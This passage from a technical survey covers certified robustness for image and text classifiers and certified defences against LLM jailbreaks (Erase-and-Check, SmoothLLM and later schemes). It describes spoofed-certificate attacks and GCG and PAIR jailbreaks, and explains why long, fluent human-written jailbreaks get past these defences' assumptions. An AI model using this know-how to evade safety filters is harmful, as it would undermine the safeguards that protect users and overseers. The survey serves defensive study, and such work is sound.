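Most available tests of certified models use corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Nobody has optimised these changes against the model, so they are an easier test than an attack.

*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) measured the average certified radius of smoothed classifiers on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, counting each wrong answer as a radius of zero. Fine-grained changes, such as noise and JPEG artefacts, reduced the radius much less than changes spread smoothly over the picture, which were fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast. At the highest severity, this second group reduced the average radius by up to 54%.

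A second test added regular wave patterns of L2 size 4 to the images. The average certified radius stayed high with fine patterns but fell below 0.3 with medium and broad ones, for all three training methods that Sun and colleagues tried. Models built with other methods still classified the corrupted images well, so the images were not too difficult. Adding a wider range of patterns to the training images restored part of the lost radius.

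The certificates on the foggy pictures were valid, but their radii were smaller or fewer of them were for correct answers. This still helps an attacker, who can add a little haze first and then have a smaller certified ball to escape. The radius that the owner measured on clear pictures no longer applies.

Models with deterministic certificates gave more mixed results. *CTBENCH* tested digit classifiers on 15 corruptions that none of them had seen in training. Compared with ordinary training, certified training either helped a great deal or did clear harm, depending on the corruption. Both certified and adversarially trained models failed most clearly when the brightness changed. Certified accuracy did not predict which models would handle corruption best.

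Some models without certificates also handle smooth changes poorly. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that L-infinity adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures, especially those with fog or altered contrast. Two earlier studies found improvements on CIFAR-10 and a smaller version of ImageNet, so the effect seems to vary with the data and the training method.

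### Radii that are too large

Certifying a larger radius can only help so much when attacks succeed just outside the current one. A certificate requires the model's prediction to stay the same for every change inside the ball, and a large ball includes some changes that alter what the picture shows.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no classifier can have certificates of L-infinity radius 0.5 for two images with different labels, however it was trained. An image in which every pixel is 0.5 is within that distance of every possible image. A classifier with such certificates for a picture of a 3 and a picture of an 8 would therefore have to label the plain grey image both "3" and "8".

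Problems can start well below this limit. At a radius of 0.4, an attacker can fade the white strokes of one digit to 0.6 and draw the strokes of another at 0.4 on the black background. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found changes within a model's proven radius after which human labellers saw a different digit. They found them for both certified and adversarially trained models. The models kept the old label, as the proof guaranteed, so they misclassified the new digit.

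These examples are consistent with the certificate, which guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same within the radius. But reading certified accuracy as a lower bound on accuracy under attack also requires that no change within the radius alters the true label, and these examples violate that condition. A larger radius is therefore an improvement only until the ball includes inputs with a different true label. That limit differs from image to image, but benchmarks use one radius for all images.

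### Why an altered image can have a certificate

Cullen, Montague and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate does not show whether the label is right or whether anyone has altered the image. Their constant classifier gives every input the same label, which it favours with a probability of 0.75. With two classes and a σ of 0.5, the smoothing formula therefore gives every image a certified radius of 0.5 × 0.674, or about 0.34.

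An attacker can use this against the four-pixel classifier. The attack of size 5 raised the score from −20 to +5, so the altered image is at a distance of 5/5 = 1 from the boundary. The certifier gives it the false label "dog" with a radius of 1, and that radius is correct. If the attacker continues in the same direction to a total distance of 8, the score reaches +20 and the false label has a radius of 4, the same as the true label had on the original image.

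An attacker who wants such a certificate must change the input more than one who only wants the wrong label. Two certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, because an input in both would need two labels. If the original has radius R and the attacker wants radius R′ for the wrong label, the change must therefore have size at least R + R′. In the example, R is 4, so the change must be at least 5 for R′ = 1 and at least 8 for R′ = 4.

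The certificate of a received image is informative if the attacker has a known limit. Suppose no attacker can make a change larger than ε and the received image has a certified radius of at least ε. The original image then lies within that radius, so the classifier gives it the same label, and any tampering has failed to change the answer. That answer may still be wrong, as it can be for a classifier that gives every image the same label. Without a known limit, which the mathematics does not provide, a large radius does not rule out a successful attack.

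### Spoofed and ghost certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking Certified Defenses*, deliberately produced certificates for wrong labels. Their Shadow Attack drops the requirement that the change to an image be small in an Lp norm. It searches for a smooth change that shifts colours only moderately, so the image still looks natural, but that moves the image deep into the region of a wrong class. The certifier then issues a certificate with a large radius for the wrong label, called a spoofed certificate.

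The changes were large enough that a person might notice them. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) tested whether smaller changes would be enough. They changed only the parts of the picture that most affect the classifier's output, followed the natural outlines of objects, and allowed L2 sizes from 2 to 10. In each setting, they attacked 100 ImageNet pictures that the defended model had classified correctly and certified.

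In one example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. A change of L2 size 4 gave it a wrong label with a radius of 1.23, while the Shadow Attack needed a change of size 13.3 for a radius of 1.14. In another, the radius rose from 0.58 to 1.23 after a change of size 6. With 1,000 votes and a σ of 0.5, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 1.23, so the classifier may well have given every noisy copy the same wrong label.

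A perturbation of size 4 spread evenly over a quarter of a 224×224 image changes each value there by about five levels out of 255. That is hard to see, but it exceeds the largest radius in the ImageNet results above, which was 3.

The attack worked against three defences based on smoothing, with σ at 0.25 in the results below.

- Against an ensemble of three networks, it produced a wrong label in nearly every attempt when any wrong label would do, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack.
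- When the wrong label had to be one chosen in advance, its success rate against the ensemble was over 80%, compared with just over 20%.
- Against DensePure, which uses a denoiser, it succeeded in 30% to 100% of attempts, depending on the size of the change. Vo and colleagues consider this defence the most effective of the three.

The false radii often equalled or exceeded the true ones, but against the ensemble with σ = 1.0, they stayed below the original radius for every attack. All the attacks assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the model and the noise level.

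Attacks that failed to produce a false certificate could still do damage. Against a single network with σ = 0.5, a perturbation of size 2 towards a chosen label made the system abstain in 84% of cases. A camera whose classifier abstains may be of little use to its owner.

To test visibility, Vo and colleagues showed people pairs of altered pictures, one from their own attack and one from the Shadow Attack. Between 58% and 74% of participants, depending on the size of the change, found the picture from Vo and colleagues' attack more natural. Participants did not compare the altered pictures with the originals, so the results do not show whether people would notice the changes at all.

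Vo and colleagues acknowledge that all of these certificates are valid. The attack shows only that a large radius is not a sign that the label is correct, though it is often read as one. An operator who used the radius as a measure of confidence, for example to decide which pictures a person should check, would have accepted many of the attacked ones.

### Rounding errors and other faults

If a program does not compute what the theorem assumes, the theorem may not apply to the running system. An adversarial example can then exist inside the stated radius, which would make the certificate false.

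Rounding is one reason a deployed model can fail on an input that a verifier certified. The proofs use real numbers, but many programs store numbers in 32 bits, which keeps about seven significant digits. In that format, 20,000,000 + 1 rounds to 20,000,000, so (20,000,000 + 1) − 20,000,000 gives 0, while (20,000,000 − 20,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A network sums thousands of terms per neuron, and the order can depend on the hardware and the software library. A score that is slightly positive in the verifier's calculation can therefore be zero or negative in the deployed model.

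Floating-point errors matter only for inputs very close to a decision boundary, but an attacker can search for such inputs. If the certificate is tight, the edge of the certified ball is a promising place to look. Exact verifiers are therefore more exposed than conservative ones, whose margin of safety may be larger than the error. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) found inputs that disproved an exact verifier's robustness claims about an already trained network.

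Programming mistakes can do more harm than rounding, as in the faulty Lipschitz certifier that Brau and colleagues describe. Unlike spoofed certificates, these faults can be fixed technically. A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true value always lies between them. This makes the radius slightly smaller and the calculation slower. The bounds must also allow for rounding in the deployed network, which may run on a different machine from the one that produced the proof.

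## Experiments with paraphrased text

Text has no scale like pixel brightness, since no word lies halfway between "film" and "movie". Certificates for text classifiers therefore need another definition of a small change. Most definitions in use do not cover ordinary paraphrasing.

### Why Lp balls suit text poorly

The most direct measure of a change to text is its L0 size, the number of words that differ, but this poorly reflects how much the meaning changes. An attacker can turn "A worthwhile way to spend two hours" into "A worthless way to waste two hours" by changing two words, but "You won't regret giving it an evening" keeps the original meaning and shares no words with it. L0 also compares texts position by position, so adding one word at the start shifts every later word and makes the texts differ almost everywhere, much as shifting an image by one pixel changes almost every pixel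 value.

Language models represent words or sentences as lists of numbers called embeddings. Distances between embeddings follow meaning more closely, and a certifier can draw an Lp ball around an embedding as it does around an image. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) computed lower and upper bounds on the distance from a text's embedding to the nearest point with a different label.

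Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the drawback of such balls the embedding gap. Most points in a ball around an embedding correspond to no sentence, whereas every point in a ball around an image is an image. Nobody can invert the embedding to list the sentences that do lie inside the ball. A proof about the ball can therefore be correct but cover no sentence except the original.

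Sentences with different meanings can also have embeddings that lie close together. Casadio and colleagues used a dataset that includes the query "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" They asked a chatbot to rephrase it, and the chatbot wrote "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the other party is a machine. If both embeddings fall inside one certified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier gives both sentences the same label, which is wrong for the second.

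*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a test of whether a ball around a text's embedding can separate paraphrases from edits that change the meaning. The user lists some edits that preserve the text's meaning and some that change it, such as adding a "not". The test then compares how far the original text is from the farthest embedding in the first list and from the nearest in the second. If the nearest meaning-changing edit is closer, no ball centered on the original can include the whole first list without including part of the second. The result holds only for the listed edits.

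### Lists of permitted words

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives each word a list of permitted replacements. The list holds up to eight of the word's nearest neighbours in an embedding designed to keep opposites apart, excluding any that would make the text much less probable under a language model. The attacker may replace every word in the text, but each only with a word from its own list.

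Jia and colleagues' examples include replacing "made" with "delivered", "best" with "better" and "films" with "movies". Suppose a review contains the sentence "They made one of the best films of the year" and the lists permit only these swaps. The attacker has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions available, including "They delivered one of the better movies of the year", and the certificate must cover all eight. It does not cover "Few films this year were as good as theirs", because one-for-one swaps from the lists cannot produce it. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to later work.

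The median film review in the IMDB collection has 10³¹ paraphrased versions, so the certifier cannot try them all and uses intervals instead. Suppose a model represents "made" by the numbers (0.2, 0.7) and "delivered" by (0.4, 0.6). The first number then lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and the second between 0.6 and 0.7. These ranges form a box that also contains points that represent no word, such as (0.2, 0.6). These extra points loosen the bounds, but the bounds remain valid. Interval bound propagation then works as it does for images.

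On 1,000 IMDB reviews, the best network trained to tighten these bounds had a certified accuracy of 74.2%. Its accuracy under Jia and colleagues' attack was 75.0%, so the bounds were nearly exact. An ordinary network of the same type classified only 7.9% of reviews correctly under attack, and in one case swapping "found" for "discovered" changed its answer. The robust training reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

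A seemingly simpler defence, giving all synonyms the same embedding so that swapping them has no effect, would also give words with opposite meanings the same embedding. This happens because each word's neighbours have neighbours of their own. Jia and colleagues found that these links joined 19,122 of 50,000 words into a single group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Later methods still use synonym lists. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) added changes to single characters. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) certified 76.45% of test reviews from IMDB and 90.58% from Yelp. It also reports that interval bounds became too loose to certify anything for BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters. *S-GBT* (2026) still defines a word's synonyms as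 its nearest neighbours in an embedding.

Attackers are not limited to the word swaps on the defender's list, and rewriting whole sentences can do more damage. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) tested an uncertified detector of AI-written text against synonym replacement and paraphrasing. Accuracy fell gradually as synonyms replaced more of the words, and more sharply under paraphrasing.

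### Random masking

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, removed the need for a list of allowed word substitutions. Their method, RanMASK, is a form of randomized smoothing that hides words instead of adding noise. It replaces a random selection of words in each copy of the text with a blank marker. The certificate covers any change to up to d words, including misspellings such as "fo0tba1l".

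The proof counts the copies that an attacker cannot affect. Suppose a news item has 40 words, RanMASK hides 90% of them, and the attacker changes 5. Each copy shows 4 words. The share of copies that show none of the changed words is

C(35, 4) / C(40, 4) = 52,360 / 91,390 = 57.3%,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. These copies are the same for the original and the altered text. If they supply "sports" votes equal to more than half of all copies, the answer stays "sports" even if the attacker wins every other copy. With 6 changed words, the unaffected share is 50.7%, so nearly all of those copies must agree. With 7 it is 44.8%, and no certificate is possible.

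Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the texts in AG News, a collection of news items in four classes, against any change to five words. On SST-2, a set of short passages from film reviews, they certified more than half against any change to two words.

Changing two words can reverse the meaning of a short review. Zeng and colleagues count an altered text as an attack only if people would still give it the original label, but their proof covers every change of up to d words. If "A worthwhile way to spend two hours" were certified as positive for changes of up to two words, the classifier would also have to call "A worthless way to waste two hours" positive. Image certificates have the same problem when the radius is so large that the ball includes a different digit.

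Heavy masking also reduces accuracy. *MaskPure* (2024) lists RanMASK's accuracy on AG News as 91.1% when it hides 90% of the words and 96.2% when it hides 40%. The same table reports a certificate for one changed word at the 40% setting, which seems to be an error. A changed word would remain visible in 60% of the copies, so an attacker could control most of the votes.

RanMASK can fail badly outside the certified radius. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) tested it on AG News against MAYA, an attack that swaps words and also rewrites phrases and sentences. MAYA succeeded on 78.0% of the texts that RanMASK had classified correctly, reducing RanMASK's accuracy to 19.8%.

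### Measuring how many paraphrases a region contains

Casadio and colleagues asked how many reworded sentences a certified region contains. They used two datasets where misclassifying a query could do harm. The first, R-U-A-Robot, has 6,800 queries, half of which a chatbot should answer by disclosing that it is a machine. The second has 2,917 queries, of which 1,417 ask for medical advice that a chatbot might have to refuse. In both datasets, the classifier has to recognise the sensitive queries.

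The language model Sentence-BERT turned each query into an embedding, and a small network classified the query from 30 numbers. The certified regions were boxes in this 30-dimensional space. Some were L-infinity balls, which are cubes with sides of 2ε centred on a query. For the others, Casadio and colleagues reworded a query several times, rotated the axes to fit the data more closely, and drew the smallest box that held the original and all the rewordings.

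They reworded the queries at three levels:

- Characters: inserting, deleting, replacing, swapping or repeating a letter, as in "Are you a robt?"
- Words: deleting, repeating or reordering words, changing the tense or number of a verb, or adding a negation.
- Sentences: rewriting the whole query with a language model, either Polyjuice or the chatbot Vicuna.

They did not use every kind on both datasets. For example, adding "no" to "pain when straightening knee" would change the medical question.

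Verifiability is the share of regions in which a verifier can prove that every point gets the intended label. Generalisability is the share of reworded sentences whose embeddings fall inside at least one region. The table shows verifiability measured with ERAN, a fast but incomplete verifier, for an ordinary network, and with Marabou, a complete verifier descended from Reluplex, for a network trained on the worst points in regions of the same kind.

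| Dataset | Region | Verifiability, ordinary network (ERAN) | Verifiability, robust training (Marabou) | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | Not reported | 1.95% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.0% | 18.5% | 38.5% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Boxes from word changes | 1.8% | 45.1% | 47.7% |
| R-U-A-Robot | One box around nearly all sensitive queries | 0.0% | Not reported | 50.9% |
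| Medical | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 97.9% | Not reported | 0.09% |
| Medical | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 5.0% | 62.6% | 28.5% |
| Medical | Boxes from Polyjuice rewrites | 50.1% | 82.2% | 28.7% |
| Medical | One box around nearly all sensitive queries | 0.0% | Not reported | 37.1% |

On the medical data, the verifier proved 97.9% of the small cubes, but all the small cubes together contained only 10 of 11,209 reworded queries. Someone who judged cubes only by verifiability would therefore choose ones that cover almost no new sentences.

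The trade-off is steep because the region has 30 dimensions. Reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.005 makes each side ten times shorter, so the volume falls by a factor of 10³⁰, from 0.1³⁰ to 0.01³⁰. The verifier then has to show that the label stays constant over a much smaller region, but most rewordings lie outside it.

The shape of a region matters as well as its size. The boxes from word changes have about the same average volume as the larger cubes, but they contain more rewordings and are easier to verify. They extend furthest in the directions that rewording moves a sentence. Together they fill about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the space that encloses the training queries, yet contain almost half of the reworded queries.

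Adding reworded queries to the training data made the proofs harder. With Polyjuice rewrites, verifiability on the medical data fell from 61.6% to 38.2% (both with Marabou), whereas training on the worst points inside the boxes raised it to 82.2%. Verifiability also depended heavily on the verifier. For the same boxes and robustly trained network, it was 57.4% with ERAN and 88.4% with α,β-CROWN.

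The generalisability figures in the table count every region, whether or not it was proved robust, so they do not measure coverage. The boxes from word changes contain 47.7% of the rewordings, but many of these rewordings lie in boxes that the verifier could not prove robust.

### How many paraphrases the proofs cover

A second experiment counted only the rewordings in proved boxes. Casadio and colleagues drew each box around a query and up to 16 rewordings from all three levels, this time using Vicuna for the sentence rewrites. They left out rewordings whose embeddings pointed in a very different direction from the original query's. After robust training, Marabou proved 73.5% of the medical boxes, and those boxes contained 70.6% of the reworded medical queries. For R-U-A-Robot, it proved 21.9% of the boxes, and those contained 21.7% of the rewordings.

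These percentages are the closest this line of research has come to measuring coverage, but they probably overstate how many new paraphrases the proofs cover. The test rewordings appear to be the same ones used to build the boxes, since the totals match. A box always contains the rewordings it was built from, which would explain why verifiability and generalisability are almost equal. The first experiment used a more varied test set on the medical data, and only 28.7% of the rewordings fell inside any Polyjuice box.

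The rewordings also started from queries that the defender already had. Casadio and colleagues note that some medical questions are in neither the dataset nor the proved boxes. A person who types a new question has not started from one of the 989 medical queries with boxes, so the first condition for coverage may fail.

The rewordings also weren't chosen to fall outside the boxes. An attacker with a copy of the embedding model and the boxes could rewrite a query until it fell outside all of them. That alone would not fool the classifier, which often answers correctly even when no proof covers the query. On reworded test queries, the same robustly trained networks recognised about 94% of the questions about robot identity and 95% of the medical ones. These rewordings were random, so a deliberate search might find more failures.

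### Faulty paraphrases and embedding errors

Boxes built from rewordings are less reliable when the rewordings change the correct label. Two people checked 290 rewordings by hand. They judged that simple character and word changes kept the correct label in 85% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset and the person. For Vicuna's rewrites, the range was 70% to 88%. The two often disagreed about which sentences had kept their label, partly because it is unclear which questions call for a chatbot to identify itself.

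Vicuna made some obvious mistakes, such as rewriting "Hair loss!" as "Baldness is upon thee!" and a question about a missed period as one about a lost object. Including such sentences makes a box larger than it needs to be, and a paraphrase attack that produced them would not be very useful.

Casadio and colleagues also measured embedding error, the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from the wrong class, counting only proved boxes. The highest error was 3 of 3,400 boxes for R-U-A-Robot, and no medical box had an error. One of the misplaced sentences was "You a chump", a rewording of "Are you a chump?", which differs by one word from a question about being a robot.

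These rates are low, but they depend on which sentences the researchers tried. They reworded the other queries in the same two datasets and did not search for harmless sentences that land in a box. A filter that blocks sensitive queries would refuse such sentences unnecessarily. If a region is instead supposed to contain only safe queries, a dangerous query that lands in it could be let through and certified as safe.

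### Larger language models

*RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models usually answer paraphrased questions more consistently, but that some inconsistency remains, including in commercial models. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) cites several studies in which rewording a question without changing its meaning made the answers substantially worse.

Proofs about embedding regions have not scaled with model size. Casadio and colleagues put the limit of α,β-CROWN at tens of millions of parameters, and their own classifiers had about ten thousand. They suggest placing a small verified classifier in front of a large language model as a filter, which could send medical questions to a tightly controlled system. The proof covers the classifier, but not the language model behind it or the model that produces the embeddings. Their benchmark for such classifiers is still part of the verification competition that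 Ladner and colleagues describe.

When Casadio and colleagues replaced their embedding model, Sentence-BERT, which has 22 million parameters, with a GPT-based model of 2.7 billion, the share of reworded medical queries in proved boxes fell from 70.6% to 25.5%. The share fell because the new boxes were many orders of magnitude larger and were harder to prove.

Like other forms of smoothing, masking works with models of any size. *RobustMask* (2025) uses it to certify systems that rank documents. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to large language models, including as a defence against jailbreaks. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The system then makes copies of the text with random words replaced by synonyms, groups the copies by meaning and takes a vote within the largest group.

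The certified radius is still measured in changed words, and it applies to the shortened text. An attacker edits the full text, where a single change could affect which words the language model keeps. Discarding copies before the vote is also risky, because Khilji and colleagues showed for images that a filtered vote can overstate the radius. Wang and colleagues prove that the radius grows if filtering increases the leading answer's share of the vote, but they don't prove that the original bound still holds for the filtered copies.

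## Tests of certified defences against jailbreaks

An attacker can send any text, so a certificate against jailbreaks has to assume something about the attack. Some published guarantees assume a limit on how much text the attacker adds or changes. Others assume that the attack stops working when the defender randomly alters the prompt. A certificate guarantees nothing about attacks that don't satisfy its assumption, so its value depends on how many real jailbreaks do.

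### Erasing the added text

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erase-and-Check, which screens a prompt before the language model answers it. The method uses a safety filter, a classifier that labels text as harmful or safe. It assumes that the attacker starts with a harmful request and adds a limited number of tokens (words or word fragments) without changing the request itself.

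In the simplest version, the attacker adds text only at the end. The procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. The system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these.

Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request of 12 tokens, and an attacker appends 5 more. With d = 20, the filter checks the full 17 tokens, then the first 16, 15, 14, 13 and 12. The 12-token version is the original request, so the system blocks the prompt whatever the 5 added tokens were. If the attacker appends 21 tokens, the prompt has 33 and the shortest version has 13. That version still contains one added token, so the filter may miss the harmful request.

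The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests, and measuring it requires no attack. On AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, it was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter. With DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 test requests. These percentages don't fall as d grows, but a larger d makes the defence slower and causes more false alarms, because the filter checks more versions of each prompt and might wrongly flag any version of a harmless one.

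The amount of computation depends heavily on where the attacker may put the added tokens. For tokens added as a single block anywhere in the prompt, Kumar and colleagues tested up to 30. The DistilBERT version passed 98.3% of harmless prompts and took 0.3 seconds for each. If the added tokens may be scattered, the procedure has to try every combination, and they tested at most 6 tokens, at 28 seconds per prompt. Erasing up to 6 tokens in every possible way gives about 60,000 versions of a 20-token prompt and about 5.6 trillion versions of a 400-token prompt.

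Erase-and-Check guarantees that a request the filter recognises as harmful stays blocked. This addresses the actual harm more directly than most guarantees do. It is more useful than guaranteeing that two prompts get the same answer, because, as Rando and colleagues objected, that answer could still be harmful. The certificate does not cover attempts to make a harmless prompt look harmful, but users have little reason to try this.

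Kumar and colleagues attacked only faster versions of the method, which have no certificate. They used GCG, an automated attack that appends a short string of gibberish to the prompt. Against the DistilBERT filter alone, 12 added tokens reduced detection from 100% to zero. A version that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts detected more than 90% of the attacked requests, and one that chooses which tokens to erase detected 94%.

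### Voting over altered copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomized smoothing to prompts. The defence makes N copies of the prompt, replaces a share of the characters in each, chosen at random, and runs the language model on every copy. A judge program labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the system returns an answer with the majority label.

The premise concerns the attack's fragility. The attacker appends a string to a harmful request, and the jailbreak fails once at least k characters of that string change. Let α be the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The vote then gives a safe answer with probability

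Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t),

summed over t from N/2, rounded up, to N. If the prompt has m characters, the attacker added s of them and the defence replaces M, then

α = Σ C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M),

summed over i from k to the smaller of M and s. This leaves out a small correction for replacements that happen to pick the same character again. The 2023 paper prints C(M, i) where C(s, i) belongs, apparently by mistake.

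In the experiments on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, including 95 added by the attacker. Altering 10% of the prompt replaces 16 characters, about 9 of them in the added string. If 8 changes in that string are enough to stop the attack, the chance that a single altered copy gives a safe answer, α, is 0.79, and a vote among ten copies gives a safe answer 99% of the time. If stopping the attack takes 17 changes, α is 0 and the vote never helps. Voting makes the more likely result for a single copy even more likely, so when α is 0.2, using ten copies lowers the chance of a safe answer to 3%.

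Without the defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to the chatbot Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. With more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. A version of GCG adapted to the defence did no better. On Vicuna and GPT-4, the defence only halved the success rate of PAIR, in which another language model writes fluent prompts, but on GPT-3.5 it cut the rate by a factor of 29. The altered characters also made the models somewhat less useful. With 20 copies and 5% of characters replaced, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

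SmoothLLM's certificate sets no maximum on how much an attacker may change a prompt. It covers an appended string of any length, provided that the string is fragile enough. A defender can measure this fragility only for known attacks.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the premise on Llama 2 and Vicuna, in versions with seven billion parameters. As more characters changed, the attacks' success rate fell quickly but levelled off above zero. For GCG against Llama 2 they fitted the curve

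success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

They therefore weakened the premise to allow the attack to succeed with probability at most ε after k or more changes. The lower bound on α is then the earlier sum multiplied by 1 − ε.

In one example, an organisation accepts an ε of 5%, which the curve reaches at k = 6. For a prompt of 240 characters with 100 added by the attacker, replacing 24 characters gives an α of at least 0.93. With ten copies, the formula then gives a chance of a safe answer above 99.9%.

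That figure is probably too optimistic. The curve averages over many attack prompts, but the defence takes its vote over copies of a single prompt. If the remaining 5% of successes come from a few prompts that still work after almost any alteration, those prompts will get past the vote however many copies the defender makes. PAIR's success rate also fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that each model and attack needs its own curve. Unlike an image certificate, the revised guarantee therefore covers only attacks that behave like those already measured.

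### The 2026 schemes

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide tokens instead of altering characters. They make several copies of the prompt, each keeping all of the system's instructions but only a random selection of the user's tokens. The model judges whether each copy is harmful, and a vote over these judgments decides the result. They also give the model extra training in judging incomplete prompts. They measure the size of an attack by the number of tokens the attacker changes.

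With 70% of the tokens visible, the reported average certified radius on GCG prompts is 14.6 tokens. GCG's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The success rates of two attacks that produce more natural text also fell, TAP's from 68.9% to 0.8% and AutoDAN's from 72.1% to 1.5%.

The reported radii do not follow from the proof. Let ρ be the share of copies that show none of the changed tokens. The proof requires the winning label to lead by more than 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem as printed requires only 1 − 2ρ. If the copies show 70% of the tokens and the attacker changes one, ρ is 0.3. The required lead is then 1.4, but even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only 1, so the proof cannot certify even a single changed token at this setting. The word-masking method RanMASK has the same limit.

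| Share of tokens visible | Median certified radius reported | Largest radius the proof allows | Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 tokens | 6 tokens | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 tokens | 3 tokens | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 tokens | 1 token | 56.1% |
| 40% | 18 tokens | 1 token | 62.4% |
| 70% | 8 tokens | 0 tokens | 67.9% |

Certifying six tokens would thus reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary questions by about half. The theorem also compares prompts of equal length, token by token, whereas GCG makes the prompt longer. These limits don't affect the measured success rates, which are good for an uncertified defence.

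*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step to SmoothLLM. The system disturbs characters and words in each copy of the prompt, then rewrites the copy as normal text, for example by correcting its spelling or paraphrasing it. The model answers the repaired copies, and a majority vote over its answers decides whether the system refuses.

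Their theorem starts from α, here the probability that the model refuses a single repaired copy. If

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N),

then the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε. For ten copies and an ε of 5%, α must be at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact vote formula gives the same 95% with an α of only about 0.70.

The theorem places no limit on the attacker's changes. It also doesn't identify which prompts have a high enough α, so someone has to measure this for each kind of attack. AutoDAN-Turbo, a later attack that combines several strategies, still succeeded 38% of the time on Vicuna. If α had been at least 0.89 for every prompt, ten copies would have kept the success rate below 5%. α must therefore have been lower than 0.89 for about a third of the prompts or more.

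### Certified budgets and public jailbreaks

Jailbreaks that people write and share are much longer than the certified budgets. *Do Anything Now* (2023) found that jailbreak prompts collected from public use averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the length of ordinary prompts. The jailbreak prompts grew longer from month to month, often after updates to ChatGPT. In *JailbreakRadar* (2024), which compared many kinds of attack, the human-written prompts averaged 677 tokens, while the bare harmful questions averaged 15.

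An attacker who turns a 15-token question into a 677-token prompt adds 662 tokens, which is 22 times the largest single block that Kumar and colleagues tested and 110 times their largest budget for scattered tokens. Even the shortest type of human-written jailbreak in *JailbreakRadar* averaged 383 tokens. GCG's strings are often only about 20 tokens long, so Erase-and-Check can cover them. Researchers designed the certificates with such automated attacks in mind.

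Raising d would not be enough. If the added text surrounds the question, the procedure has to erase two blocks at once. For a 600-token prompt and blocks of up to 300 tokens, that means checking several billion versions. Many jailbreaks also don't contain the plain question, because the attacker has reworded it or spread it over the prompt, so erasing text cannot recover a request that the filter can detect. This can happen even in short prompts. One kind of attack in *JailbreakRadar* averages only 38 tokens, but it rewords the request instead of adding to it.

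SmoothLLM's effectiveness depends less on an attack's length than on how easily character changes break it. At roughly four characters per token, a 555-token prompt has about 2,200 characters, and the defence would replace about 220 of them. A person or a capable language model can usually still read the result. A fluent jailbreak can therefore survive these changes because it depends on its meaning, while GCG's strings work only if nearly all their characters are intact.

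A different premise based on the prompt's form would be hard to find. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) measured the complexity of conversations from several public datasets and found that jailbreak attempts largely overlapped with ordinary conversations on this measure. It identified the attempts automatically by the toxicity of the user's text, so it probably missed politely worded ones. *Do Anything Now* likewise found that most jailbreaks resemble harmless prompts in which the user asks for a game or a story.

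### The August 2026 audit

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested the defences against such prompts. They took most of their 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, such as discussion forums, code repositories and research datasets, and wrote some themselves. The prompts averaged about 396 tokens. The team ran six open-weight models, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, on its own workstation. Before looking at the results, they wrote down each defence's premise and the pattern they expected if it failed.

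The audit covers six defences and 13,800 records. Besides SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check, it includes four that do not certify prompts:

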